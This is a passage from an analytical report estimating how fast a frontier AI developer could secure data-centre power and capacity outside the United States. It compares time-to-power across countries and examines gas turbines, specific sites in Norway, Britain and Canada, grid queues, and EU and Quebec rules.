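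An old industrial site can be an exception. In *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the project's American sites, Epoch AI expects the data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, to use a substation that already serves the Foxconn plant there. But Epoch AI also expects its capacity to be at most 0.3 gigawatts, so a connection like this would not be enough for a gigawatt campus.

A new site is far from full load when its first chips start running, because developers open large campuses one building at a time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow a year for this ramp-up at a 100-megawatt site. For Microsoft's much larger Fairwater site, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast 18 months between the first phase and full operation.

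### Ten countries compared

The most detailed international comparison is the June 2026 Carnegie report by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They define time to power as the period from project approval to first operation. A project is approved once the developer has all its major permits and a confirmed source of power, so that construction can begin. In practice, they measure from the date the developer announces the project, or from the reported start of construction if they have no announcement date, until the first part of the data centre is working.

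The published figure for each country is the average of two estimates. One assumes the data centre waits for a grid connection, and the other assumes it runs on gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready. For the United States, the estimates are 30 months with the grid and 18 with on-site power, which average 24. A developer planning a particular site should therefore expect something closer to 30 months if it waits for the grid, or 18 if it starts with on-site power.

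The table adds their one-year ramp to each figure to show when a 100-megawatt site would reach full load.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Months to full load | Later than in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 | 2 months earlier |
| United States | 24 | 36 | – |
| Australia, Canada, Finland, France, India | Mostly 24 to 36 | Mostly 36 to 48 | Up to about 12 months |
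| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 | 10 months |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 | 16 months |
| Germany | 42 | 54 | 18 months |

The last column matters most for a planned move. If a developer built its next site in Britain instead of Texas, it would get the new capacity about ten months later. After a forced exit, it would wait the full 34 months for a new British site, and another year for it to reach full load.

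The American figures are the best supported. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 23 American data centres in Epoch AI's database and dropped three that had no start date. They sorted the other 20 by main power source and averaged the time from the start of the project to the first operational phase, using expected dates for phases that were not yet open. The average was 13 months for sites using mainly on-site power and 25 months for those using mainly the grid.

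They then added five months to each average, partly because grid queues had grown since the earlier projects and because Epoch AI may be more likely to track unusually large and fast sites. The sample also included Colossus 1, where xAI ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits. Industry sources had told the researchers to expect 12 to 18 months with on-site power, so their estimate of 18 months is at the cautious end of that range. Without the added five months, the American figure would be 19 months, and every other country would look five months slower relative to the United States unless its own estimate also fell.

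The evidence for other countries is much thinner. For the Indian grid, the researchers estimate 39 months, based mainly on two Colt data centre projects, in Mumbai and Chennai, that took roughly three and a half years each. They also considered several older, smaller projects that generally took two to three years. They have moderate-to-high confidence in their American figures but only moderate-to-low confidence in the rest. The Emirati figure depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE, and leaves out the effects of the war in Iran. In their war scenarios, the researchers add six months or a year.

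Phillips-Robins and colleagues leave out finding a site, planning and getting the first land permits, which is the biggest omission for a company that wants to move. They exclude these steps because they are hard to measure and developers often buy sites from firms that have already done them. They include waits for a grid connection, but would not count any time a project spent in the queue before it was announced. The starting point can make a big difference. Elsewhere in the report, they write that Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre.

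A developer preparing many American sites may already have done this work there, but abroad it would have to start over or buy a site where the work has been done. The differences in the table could therefore understate the delay for the first foreign site, though probably less so for later ones.

The model's 100-megawatt site is also small by current standards. In late 2026 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Twelve 100-megawatt sites would be a poor substitute for one that size in a large training run.

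### On-site gas power

Developers can avoid the grid queue by burning natural gas in turbines or piston engines next to the data centre, which can save a year or more. Obtaining the equipment usually takes one to two years in the United States, and developers can put up the building in the meantime. Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene site, ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. The Texas environmental regulator granted a permit for ten turbines on 22 January 2025, 11 days after Crusoe applied. By January 2026 Crusoe had completed 360 megawatts of generating capacity at the site, according to Cleanview.

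As more developers have chosen gas, generating equipment has become harder to get. Industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that turbines of about 50 megawatts or more now take two to three years, or longer, to be delivered. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. A developer that ordered large turbines today might wait as long for them as for a grid connection. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, although their supply is also tightening. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, can be delivered in only three to four months but cost much more.

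Power from on-site gas costs more than grid electricity in most markets. The operator has to bring in fuel and maintain the machines. It also needs spare generators, and often batteries, to keep the data centre running when a turbine stops. Most operators accept the extra cost because opening late would cost them more, but they plan to switch to the grid when they can.

Generating power on site works well for sites of a few hundred megawatts. Colossus 1 used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines before a 150-megawatt grid connection replaced some of them. Contractors have little experience with gigawatt-scale projects, and keeping the supply reliable is harder at that size. Cleanview lists up to 620 gas engines, with a combined capacity of about 2.58 gigawatts, at the Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Satellite images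 from 13 April 2026 showed five buildings under construction but no generating equipment, although Vantage and Oracle had said the first building would open in the second half of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the tenth and last building will be operational in November 2028, a little over three years after land clearing began.

Some proposals are larger still. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists an 11-gigawatt campus in Amarillo, Texas, that would use nuclear, gas, solar and wind power, and Meta's 7-gigawatt Hyperion in Louisiana, which would use gas and solar. These figures are only announced plans, and no developer has yet run an off-grid campus of that size.

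A developer moving abroad would need a host country that allows on-site gas power and has enough gas near the site. Emissions could be an obstacle in countries with strict climate targets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a gas plant Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. They think that without on-site power, American timelines would be closer to Germany's. If so, a foreign government could shorten its own timelines considerably by making on-site power easy to approve, as long as the developer could get the turbines.

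Solar panels with batteries would avoid the turbine shortage and the emissions, but they need a lot of land and storage. A solar developer who works on data centres of more than 100 megawatts told the researchers that permitting was the main obstacle.

### The fastest American sites

Abilene and New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, are among the fastest large sites so far. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI works them out from satellite images, permits and company statements, so most of the opening dates are estimates. The megawatt figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

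| | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | 31 May 2024 | 9 February 2024 |
| First buildings fully running | 103 MW after 16 months | 398 MW after 16 months |
| After about two years | 412 MW after 24 months | 626 MW after 22 months |
| Autumn 2026 | 824 MW after 29 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI switched on the first phase at Abilene in 13 months, and in another that this phase was operational about 16 months after construction began. Epoch AI's dates suggest that these are two separate events. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, about 13 months after land clearing started. Building 1 was fully running around 26 September, after 16 months. Thirteen months is therefore the better figure for the first chips, and 16 for a substantial amount of usable computing.

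Their figure of 147 megawatts for the first phase probably also refers to Building 1. Epoch AI's *Changelog* estimates that 200 megawatts of computing equipment at Abilene needs about 300 megawatts in total. At that ratio, the 103 megawatts of equipment in Building 1 would need about 155.

Abilene also had a head start because the site already had a 200-megawatt substation, which dated from 2022 and which its owners expanded in 2024. Epoch AI considers the substation large enough for the first two buildings. Crusoe finished the gas plant in January 2026, months after the first phase opened, although five turbines were in place by the previous September. The existing substation probably contributed at least as much to the early opening as gas did. A developer who wants a fast site abroad would do well to look first at places that already have a large grid connection.

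At New Carlisle, the builders continued construction while air-quality permitting was under way. Satellite images show crews clearing land in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings opened in June 2025. Some accounts make the project look faster, including DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), which reports that construction started in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months.

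Adding to an existing campus can take nearly as long as starting one. The next 14 buildings at New Carlisle already had some foundations in May 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to be operational until March 2028. It bases this estimate on the first 16 buildings, which took 22 months from the same stage.

These two sites each took about 16 months to grow from their first chips or first running buildings to roughly a gigawatt. As a rough estimate, a large campus abroad that opened 24 to 36 months after approval and then grew at the same pace would reach that size 40 to 52 months after approval. If it were approved at the end of 2026, it would get there between spring 2030 and spring 2031.

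That is optimistic, because it combines a typical foreign opening date with one of the fastest ramps on record. The grid may supply a large site in stages over many years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite what they call an extreme case, a 720-megawatt project in Northumberland, England, that is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036, according to its planning documents.

### Whether American sites are getting slower

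Even Abilene has fallen behind schedule. Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings there in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI estimates they opened in late May, but Cleanview wrote in June that they were not yet online. In April, Epoch AI moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

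Many opening dates announced across the industry were never realistic. Developers originally announced 2026 openings for nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 gigawatts. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027* now forecasts that around 200 projects totaling about 10 gigawatts will open that year. SynMax sells such forecasts, and its numbers mostly show that companies announce far more than they build. They are weaker evidence that a typical site now takes longer once construction has begun.

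Political opposition could matter more. In August 2026 Brookings reported that bills to pause new data centres statewide were advancing in some states with support from both parties, and that county moratoriums were already in effect. Some governors were turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use. Lordstown had banned future data centres by April, and OpenAI's planned site in Michigan faced local opposition. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought unlikely to take effect.

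A local ban has little effect on the national average if developers can build in the next county or state. Texas is harder to replace, so its August 2026 pause on grid approvals could matter more. Epoch AI tracks 15 large AI data centres there, more than in any other state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues were also thinking of places like Texas when they estimated 24 months for the United States. The pause would delay new grid-connected projects by at least as long as it lasted. Sites with their own gas power could still open, but they would rely on that more expensive supply for longer, and more developers would compete for turbines.

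If the typical American site took a year longer, the wait would be 36 months. Britain, at 34, would be slightly faster, and Germany would be six months slower instead of 18. In the Carnegie model, which also considers costs, a one-year delay moves the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

A slowdown in US construction would help a developer that moved only if its causes were specific to the United States, such as moratoriums and grid pauses. Shortages of turbines and transformers would slow projects in other countries too. If the slowdown were confined to the United States, a developer making a planned move would lose less time by building abroad. One that had been forced out would still wait just as long for its new site, but its US rivals would be adding capacity more slowly in the meantime.

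## Power and data-centre capacity in Europe

A developer that needed European computing soon would try to rent it before building. In late 2026 it would find a handful of AI sites of around 100 megawatts. Most are unfinished, and the biggest already have tenants. Many belong to neoclouds, young companies that fill data centres with AI chips and rent out the computing power.

### What a developer could rent now

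Anthropic has rented one of the largest of these data centres. In August 2026 the neocloud Volta Infra Holdings announced a six-year, $10 billion contract with an unnamed AI company for a data centre in Tydal, Norway. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*. Volta leases the site from Bitdeer, a bitcoin mining company. The site has 133 megawatts in total, of which 121 are for computing equipment, according to w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026). The data centre will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300, and Volta plans to hand over the capacity in two phases by the end of March 2027.

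Bitdeer is converting an existing cryptocurrency mining site in Norway into an AI data centre. The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Contracts DCI for 180 MW AI Data Center Development in Norway* gives December 2026 as the planned completion date, which would be out of reach for a new site. Bitdeer's site runs on local hydropower and has two grid connections. A mining site can therefore save an AI developer years of waiting, as the old substation did at Abilene, although it still needs liquid cooling and a much faster network.

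The chips could still arrive late. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the end of August JPMorgan was only starting to approach lenders about $5 billion for Volta's projects. Stanciuc points out that Volta can't leave its 16-year lease before the tenth year, while Anthropic's contract lasts only six years. Lenders might worry about who would pay for the four years in between.

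Tydal is also small by Anthropic's standards. Its 121 megawatts are about an eighth of what New Carlisle had in autumn 2026 and less than 2 percent of the 8.5 gigawatts that Amazon and Google have agreed to supply.

The other large Norwegian site is in Narvik, where the London neocloud Nscale plans 230 megawatts. According to Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026), the contractor Hent is putting up three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and expects to finish in 2027. Microsoft is renting 30,000 Rubin GPUs there, in addition to an earlier $6.2 billion deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* also cites a Bloomberg report that Google will take an Nscale data centre in London. A developer could still rent computing in these buildings from Microsoft or Google. Anthropic already buys from both,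 but it would compete with their other customers for the capacity.

Nscale's contract with Anthropic is for a site in West Virginia. CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*, a Reuters report, puts it at about 460 megawatts over six years, or roughly $16 million per megawatt per year, against $12.5 million at Tydal. The two contracts may not cover the same services, but the cost of Norway doesn't seem to be why Anthropic went to West Virginia. The West Virginia campus is planned to have up to 2 gigawatts of its own gas power, and its first phase should open at the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Nscale had no comparable site to offer in Norway.

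### Europe against New Carlisle

Phillips-Robins and colleagues claim that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together hold less computing power than New Carlisle. To check this, the table lists the European sites with published sizes that a developer would be most likely to hear about. Where the source gives only a number of chips, the estimate allows two kilowatts per chip, which is generous for older ones.

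| Site | Size | Main customer | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers, several countries | 57,000 accelerators, about 115 MW | Mostly researchers | Running |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW planned | Microsoft | First 100 MW due in 2027 |
| Tydal, Norway | 121 MW | Anthropic, through Volta | Handover due by March 2027 |
| Loughton, England | 23,040 GPUs, about 50 MW | None since Microsoft left | Grid power delayed to the 2030s |
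| Cobalt Park, England | About 35 MW, not all for AI | Various | Running, with no expansion under way |

Even with every unfinished megawatt included, the total is only about 550, or little more than half of New Carlisle's 1,037.

The list leaves out Mistral, the French AI developer, which invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026. At the British reseller's price for a GB300 rack, £3 billion would buy at most about 270 megawatts of racks, even if none of it went on buildings. Adding this would bring Europe's total to around 820 megawatts, still short of the Indiana campus.

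The claim looks right for publicly reported sites, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues word it, but it may understate the continent's total. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also have their own data centres in Europe and don't publish how much AI equipment is in them. This unreported capacity would be of limited help to a newcomer, since its owners are presumably already using it or renting it out. Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing power, because Rubin chips will do more with each megawatt than the older Trainium chips at New Carlisle.

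### Grid queues, and where they are shorter

For anything larger than Tydal, a developer would probably have to build a new site, and in much of Europe the wait for a grid connection would determine the opening date. Reported waits are up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, five to seven in Britain, three to five in Spain and under three in Italy, compared with one to three in most of the United States. The established hubs of Amsterdam, Frankfurt and London are poor places to start because they are in the three countries with the longest waits.

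Grid connection times can vary widely within a country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put them at roughly three years in Scotland and five or more in the rest of Britain. They describe the German grid as one of Europe's most congested and mention reports that some developers are going to Belgium instead. Grimm is more hopeful about Germany, noting that it planned and built its first liquefied natural gas terminal in ten months and that Tesla's factory in Brandenburg also went up fairly quickly. These projects are good evidence that German officials can speed up permits and construction when they want to. They are weaker evidence about the grid, since neither needed a gigawatt of electricity.

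The Nordic countries and France are faster for somewhat different reasons. Finland lets developers go through several permit procedures at once, and its large wind farms often produce more power than the country needs, though its transmission lines are a weaker point. In northern Norway, demand is low and the lines to the rest of the country are poor, so hydropower plants have electricity they can't easily sell elsewhere. Grimm gives this as a reason for the low prices at Narvik. Northern Sweden also has more hydropower and wind power than local users need.

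France has a large nuclear fleet, and its government has identified about 30 data-centre sites where land permitting is complete, and four sites that are near power stations and could be connected to the grid almost immediately. A developer that chose one of these sites would avoid much of the early work that the Carnegie timelines leave out.

Northern Norway's spare electricity has attracted buyers, though, and there is now a queue for it too. Nscale wants to build a data centre of up to a gigawatt in Hemnes. Valle (2026) reports in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that the queue is already full and that someone ahead of Nscale would have to drop out to make room. The company has also applied for 140 megawatts at another site near Narvik. A developer that applied in 2027 would be behind both requests, so it might do better to rent space from Nscale.

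Data centres could also shorten the wait by using less power when the grid is busiest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their demand 1 percent of the time, or less than 90 hours a year. A training run could save its progress and pause for a few hours, but a data centre that serves customers would need batteries or another site to take over. Grid operators would also have to change their connection rules, so a developer couldn't rely on this for a site it wanted to open in 2028.

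Data centres in Europe could also generate power on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Spain among the regions where solar panels with batteries might compete with gas turbines on cost. Because solar panels need so much land, they would suit a medium-sized site better than a gigawatt campus.

### What happened to the announced projects

Stargate Norway, in Narvik, was OpenAI's first European data-centre project. OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it in July 2025 and planned 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and 230 megawatts by the end of 2026, and 520 megawatts later, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

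OpenAI never signed a lease at the Norwegian site. It had discussed taking about half of the capacity, but Microsoft took the space instead in April 2026, according to a *CNBC* report relayed by Liberal.gr. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was moving ahead in Norway through Microsoft. OpenAI had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and renting Norwegian computing through Azure would count towards that. The direct lease had fallen through for reasons that had little to do with Norway, although reports that spring described the project itself as on hold.

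Construction at Narvik continued, and in early November Seglsten (2026) still described it as a site under development with Microsoft in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*. But the project is well behind the original plan of 230 megawatts by the end of 2026. Nscale should instead have 100 megawatts at some point in 2027.

Stargate UK was much smaller than its name suggested. OpenAI had agreed to "explore" renting up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later, or about 16 megawatts at first and 62 later. The only named site was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. When OpenAI paused the project on 9 April, nobody had applied for planning permission to expand there, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

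OpenAI blamed the pause on energy costs and regulation. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* quotes the company's promise to go ahead once conditions are right for long-term investment. The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright. Two weeks before the pause, the British government had backed away from letting AI companies train freely on copyrighted works. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called this explanation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright issues. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, suspected that OpenAI was also reducing its risks before a stock-market listing and pressing ministers for support. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reports that OpenAI had no plans to expand its main Texas site either. The pause may therefore have had as much to do with OpenAI's budget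 as with conditions in Britain.

Loughton, on the edge of London, is a clearer case of a site that failed for lack of power. Microsoft was its main customer, and it was to have 23,040 GB300 GPUs (Radar Digital, *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse*, 2026). Then its grid connection slipped to the 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. Nscale says it remains committed to the site (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). Microsoft has since turned down an option on more of Nscale's capacity in Texas, so it may have had other reasons for leaving. But a wait into the 2030s would be enough to lose almost any AI customer. Loughton needed only about 50 megawatts, so keeping a British project small does not guarantee it a timely connection.

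The 720-megawatt Northumberland project is at the other end of the scale. If its power grows evenly from its opening in 2030 until 2036, it will gain about 120 megawatts a year, roughly the capacity of Tydal. New Carlisle added more than 400 megawatts in the ten months to autumn 2026.

Europe's publicly supported projects are further behind. The EU originally planned up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At two kilowatts per chip, five sites would together use about a gigawatt, roughly as much as New Carlisle. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. A year later it had not issued its formal call for proposals, and nobody had started construction, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Shamir reports that the EU has since scaled down its plans. Grimm says the programme lacks a customer. A developer with a large order might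 fill that role, but it would still have to wait for member states to agree on a site.

Volta says it has more than a gigawatt of planned power in the near term, but this is spread across Europe and North America. Verdict's *Volta secures $10bn AI lab partnership, $5bn infrastructure programme* describes Tydal as Volta's first project. Anthropic's recruitment of data-centre staff in London suggests that it is looking for capacity beyond Tydal. So far, Tydal is the only large European site Anthropic is known to have rented for itself.

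### Which EU rules depend on location

A developer that trains in Europe would come under some rules that don't apply to it in Texas. But several of the best-known EU rules apply to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it trains its models.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to companies that offer such models on the European market, wherever they trained them. These companies must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its developer must also test for those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Every frontier developer that sells in Europe already has these duties, whether its chips are in Indiana or Finland.

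Copyright depends much more on place, because training involves copying huge numbers of texts and images, and each country's law governs the copies made on its territory. An EU directive of 2019 allows companies to copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved this right. Owners of online works have to reserve it in a machine-readable way. American developers rely instead on fair use, an exception that US courts apply case by case. A developer that ignored reservations when training in America could be sued in Europe if it trained on the same data there. Assembling the dataset in Texas first wouldn't help, because the European cluster would have to copy it again.

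On paper, the AI Act narrows this difference. It requires developers to respect such reservations as part of their copyright policy, and according to its preamble, this applies wherever training takes place. But a regulator enforces the Act, whereas a copyright owner can sue over each instance of copying.

Britain is stricter still, because its copyright exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in a London court because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. A developer with a training cluster in Northumberland would not have that defence.

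Running a finished model raises fewer of these problems, but still some. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled differently on whether a trained model can itself contain a copy of the works.

The General Data Protection Regulation already covers American companies when they offer services to people in the EU. If a developer trained models at its own European establishment, the regulation would cover all the personal data it used there, including data about Americans. The developer would need a legal basis for using that data and a way to handle objections. Norway applies the same regulation although it isn't in the EU, and Britain has kept a similar law.

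EU law requires operators to report the energy performance of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Data centres above one megawatt must also reuse their waste heat unless this isn't technically or economically feasible. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 is stricter. As passed, it limits new data centres to 1.2 times the electricity their computing equipment uses, and requires those opening from July 2028 to reuse 20 percent of their energy. Modern cooling should meet the electricity limit, and Tydal's figures give a ratio of 1.1. The reuse requirement would be much harder for a very large campus to meet. Unless it qualified for an exemption, a one-gigawatt site would have to find users for 200 megawatts of heat, and few remote places with cheap land have a heating network of that size.

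The Commission has been working on a Cloud and AI Development Act that should make data centres easier to build, but Shamir notes that it has been delayed repeatedly. These laws would affect a developer's choice of country and the legal risk of training, but they would probably affect the opening date less than the grid would.

### When Europe could supply one newcomer

The dates below are rough estimates for a developer that has no European site and commits the money at the end of 2026. Anthropic is slightly ahead of this schedule because of Tydal.

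| Capacity for one developer | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | End of 2027 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| 1 GW on one campus | Spring 2030 | Mid-2032 | 2038 |
| 3 GW on three campuses | Spring 2032 | Mid-2035 | Early 2040s |

The developer would need another mining site like Tydal, or one of the French sites beside a power station, to have 100 megawatts by the end of 2027. Volta's schedule allows less than eight months between the lease and the final handover, but Bitdeer had already begun preparing the site, so a year is a more realistic minimum. In the middle case, the developer buys a prepared site in one of the faster countries and waits about 30 months for the first chips. Filling the first building takes a few more months, as at Abilene. The late date assumes a grid connection in Britain or Germany that takes about five years.

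The early date for a gigawatt assumes 24 months to the first chips and then growth as fast as at Abilene or New Carlisle. At the end of 2026, the developer would have to take over a project that already had its permits and power. France's gigawatt-scale plans are the obvious candidates, but no European campus has yet grown that fast. The middle case adds a year to find a site and secure its power, then allows 30 months to the first chips and two more years to reach full size. The late case starts in 2030 and grows by 120 megawatts a year, like the Northumberland project.

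For 3 gigawatts, the developer would need campuses in several countries, or in several regions with spare power. The assumed gap between one campus and the next is a year in the table's early case, 18 months in the middle case and two years in the late case. These gaps allow for the limited supply of specialised crews, turbines and transformers. They also depend on the developer getting the best sites ahead of Microsoft, Google and Mistral, which is far from certain.

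Capacity for serving customers could grow faster than these dates suggest, because a developer could rent ten 100-megawatt sites in different countries instead of waiting for one campus. Training would benefit much less from separate sites, and a company that had just lost its American sites would need a lot of capacity for both. Cahalane thinks Anthropic would need two gigawatts immediately, which Europe could not provide until around the end of 2033 in the middle case.

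## Power and data-centre capacity in Canada

A developer that found Europe's grids full could look to Canada, which has large supplies of gas and hydropower but few AI data centres. *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure* (Shandal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts Canada's AI capacity at 0.3 gigawatts, less than a third of New Carlisle's. It estimates AI capacity outside China at 19 gigawatts in 2025, so Canada's share would be about 1.6 percent.

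Companies have announced plans for 3.5 to 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Canada by 2030. Shandal and colleagues expect Canadian users to need 1.3 gigawatts by then, which would leave more than 2 gigawatts for foreign customers. Boston Consulting Group published their study, and one of them runs Capital Power, which could sell electricity to new data centres, so their optimism about growth deserves some caution.

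### What a developer could rent now

The telecommunications company Bell is building AI data centres to rent to other companies, with a target capacity of 800 megawatts. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Inside Bell’s all-Canadian plan to power the country’s AI future* that by July Bell had sold more than two-fifths of this capacity in advance. The table lists Bell’s known leases and the first AI site of its rival Telus.

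| Site | Power | Taken by |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood, Saskatchewan (Bell) | 300 MW, opening in 2027 | Cerebras, up to 160 MW; CoreWeave, the rest |
| Kamloops, British Columbia (Bell) | 7 MW | Groq |
| Merritt, British Columbia (Bell) | 6.5 MW, with a deal to roughly double it | Buzz HPC, partly for the AI developer Cohere |
| Manitoba (Bell) | 5 MW | Buzz HPC |
| Rimouski, Quebec (Telus) | Small | Sold out |

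Only Sherwood would be much use to a frontier developer, and two American companies have already taken it. One of them, CoreWeave, is a neocloud, so a developer could try to rent computing there from CoreWeave.

Bell's leases in the table total about 325 megawatts, roughly what it had sold. That suggests its largest planned sites in British Columbia still need tenants. In 2025, Bell secured 500 megawatts of hydropower for six data centres there. Green Street News' *Bell Canada plans to create a national data-centre network* lists two more sites in Kamloops at 26 megawatts each. These and the two in the table account for about 65 megawatts, so the other two could have more than 400 between them.

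Bell provides the building, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own chips. This would suit a developer that had moved its chips out of the United States but had nowhere to run them. Cerebras has disclosed a ten-year Canadian lease worth US$2.2 billion, signed in the month Bell announced Sherwood. If the lease is for Cerebras's 160 megawatts at Sherwood, it costs about US$1.4 million per megawatt per year. Anthropic's contract for Tydal costs about nine times as much per megawatt, but that price includes the computing.

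### Quebec

Quebec spent years attracting data centres with cheap hydropower. In October 2026 an executive of Hydro-Québec, the province's publicly owned utility, told the energy regulator that "the era of energy surpluses is now behind us", according to Global News' *Hydro-Québec to face off against industry actors like Google*. Another executive explained in 98.5 FM's *Hydro-Québec, 200 milliards à investir* that low reservoirs and fast-growing demand have forced the utility to import electricity, and that it plans to invest C$200 billion by 2035.

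Since 2023, any data centre in Québec that wants 5 megawatts or more has needed the provincial government's permission. The law firm BLG's *Data centre regulation in Québec* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer applies to both the energy ministry and Hydro-Québec, which compare projects with one another instead of taking them in order of arrival. They look for the greatest benefit per megawatt, including jobs, investment and reuse of waste heat. The ministry can refuse the project, defer it or approve it provisionally. After a provisional approval, the developer must meet conditions, such as financial guarantees, to get the final authorisation.

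A large training campus would be a weak candidate, because it employs few people for the power it uses. An American developer might also have to explain how it served the province's political aims. Le Journal de Joliette reported in *L'ouverture aux centres de données d'Hydro-Québec inquiète les industriels* that early in 2026 the government wanted data centres partly to build Quebec's "digital sovereignty" and keep residents' data away from large American technology companies. Other industries were already struggling to get electricity for their own expansion.

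Québec has little power left for new data centres. Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026) lists 20 data-centre accounts of 5 megawatts or more. Together they peaked at 187 megawatts in 2025, but they had permission to draw 662 megavolt-amperes (roughly the same number of megawatts). Hydro-Québec expects that this group could reach 1,000 megawatts by 2035. If existing customers use all the power they are permitted, only about 340 of those megawatts would remain for new projects. Niquet's *Les centres de données veulent l'équivalent en électricité de 2 millions* (2026), citing Radio-Canada, reports that data centres have asked the government for 2,500 megawatts, about half of all the power that applicants want.

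The quickest way into Quebec might therefore be to rent from existing data-centre owners, who together are allowed to draw about 475 megavolt-amperes more than they use. Some have presumably promised that capacity to customers, and some of the buildings would need liquid cooling.

Hydro-Québec also wants to nearly double the price for large data centres, to an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour. Its consultant Alexis Renaud-Bezot told the regulator that this would not deter developers, because they now care more about getting enough power than its price. Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Google disputed his comparison with other markets. The hearing resumes in December, and BLG thinks a decision could come by the end of the year or in early 2027.

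The proposed rate would also require each large data centre to commit to a ten-year schedule for increasing its demand. If its peak in any year were less than 60 percent of the scheduled amount, it would pay for unused power. If its peak went above 110 percent, it would pay double the energy price on the excess. These terms could be awkward for a developer that had just lost its American sites, because it would want to grow as fast as possible but might not know when its chips would arrive.

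### Alberta

Alberta has more room for a large campus because it lets developers build their own gas plants, but its grid has little spare capacity. *Large Load Integration* (2025), published by the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the grid, explained that large connection requests were outpacing available generation. AESO allowed 1,200 megawatts for data centres that planned to open in 2027 or 2028, and has since given all of it to two projects, GLDC Load (970 megawatts) and Keephills (230 megawatts). Every other request has to wait for the next phase.

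By 30 July 2026, companies had asked to connect about 19,565 megawatts of data centres to Alberta's grid, about 1.5 times the province's record peak demand of 12,800 megawatts, according to the Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?*. Many of these requests are probably speculative, like those in the United States, and they make it harder for AESO to tell which projects are serious.

The 970-megawatt project is Greenlight, whose partners have proposed 1.8 gigawatts in total. The Logic reports an analyst's view that Meta's campus could become much larger than this. The Alberta government describes a Meta campus in Sturgeon County with a grid connection and a new C$4.6 billion power station next to it. This campus appears to be the same project. If so, one American company has taken four-fifths of Alberta's first allocation.

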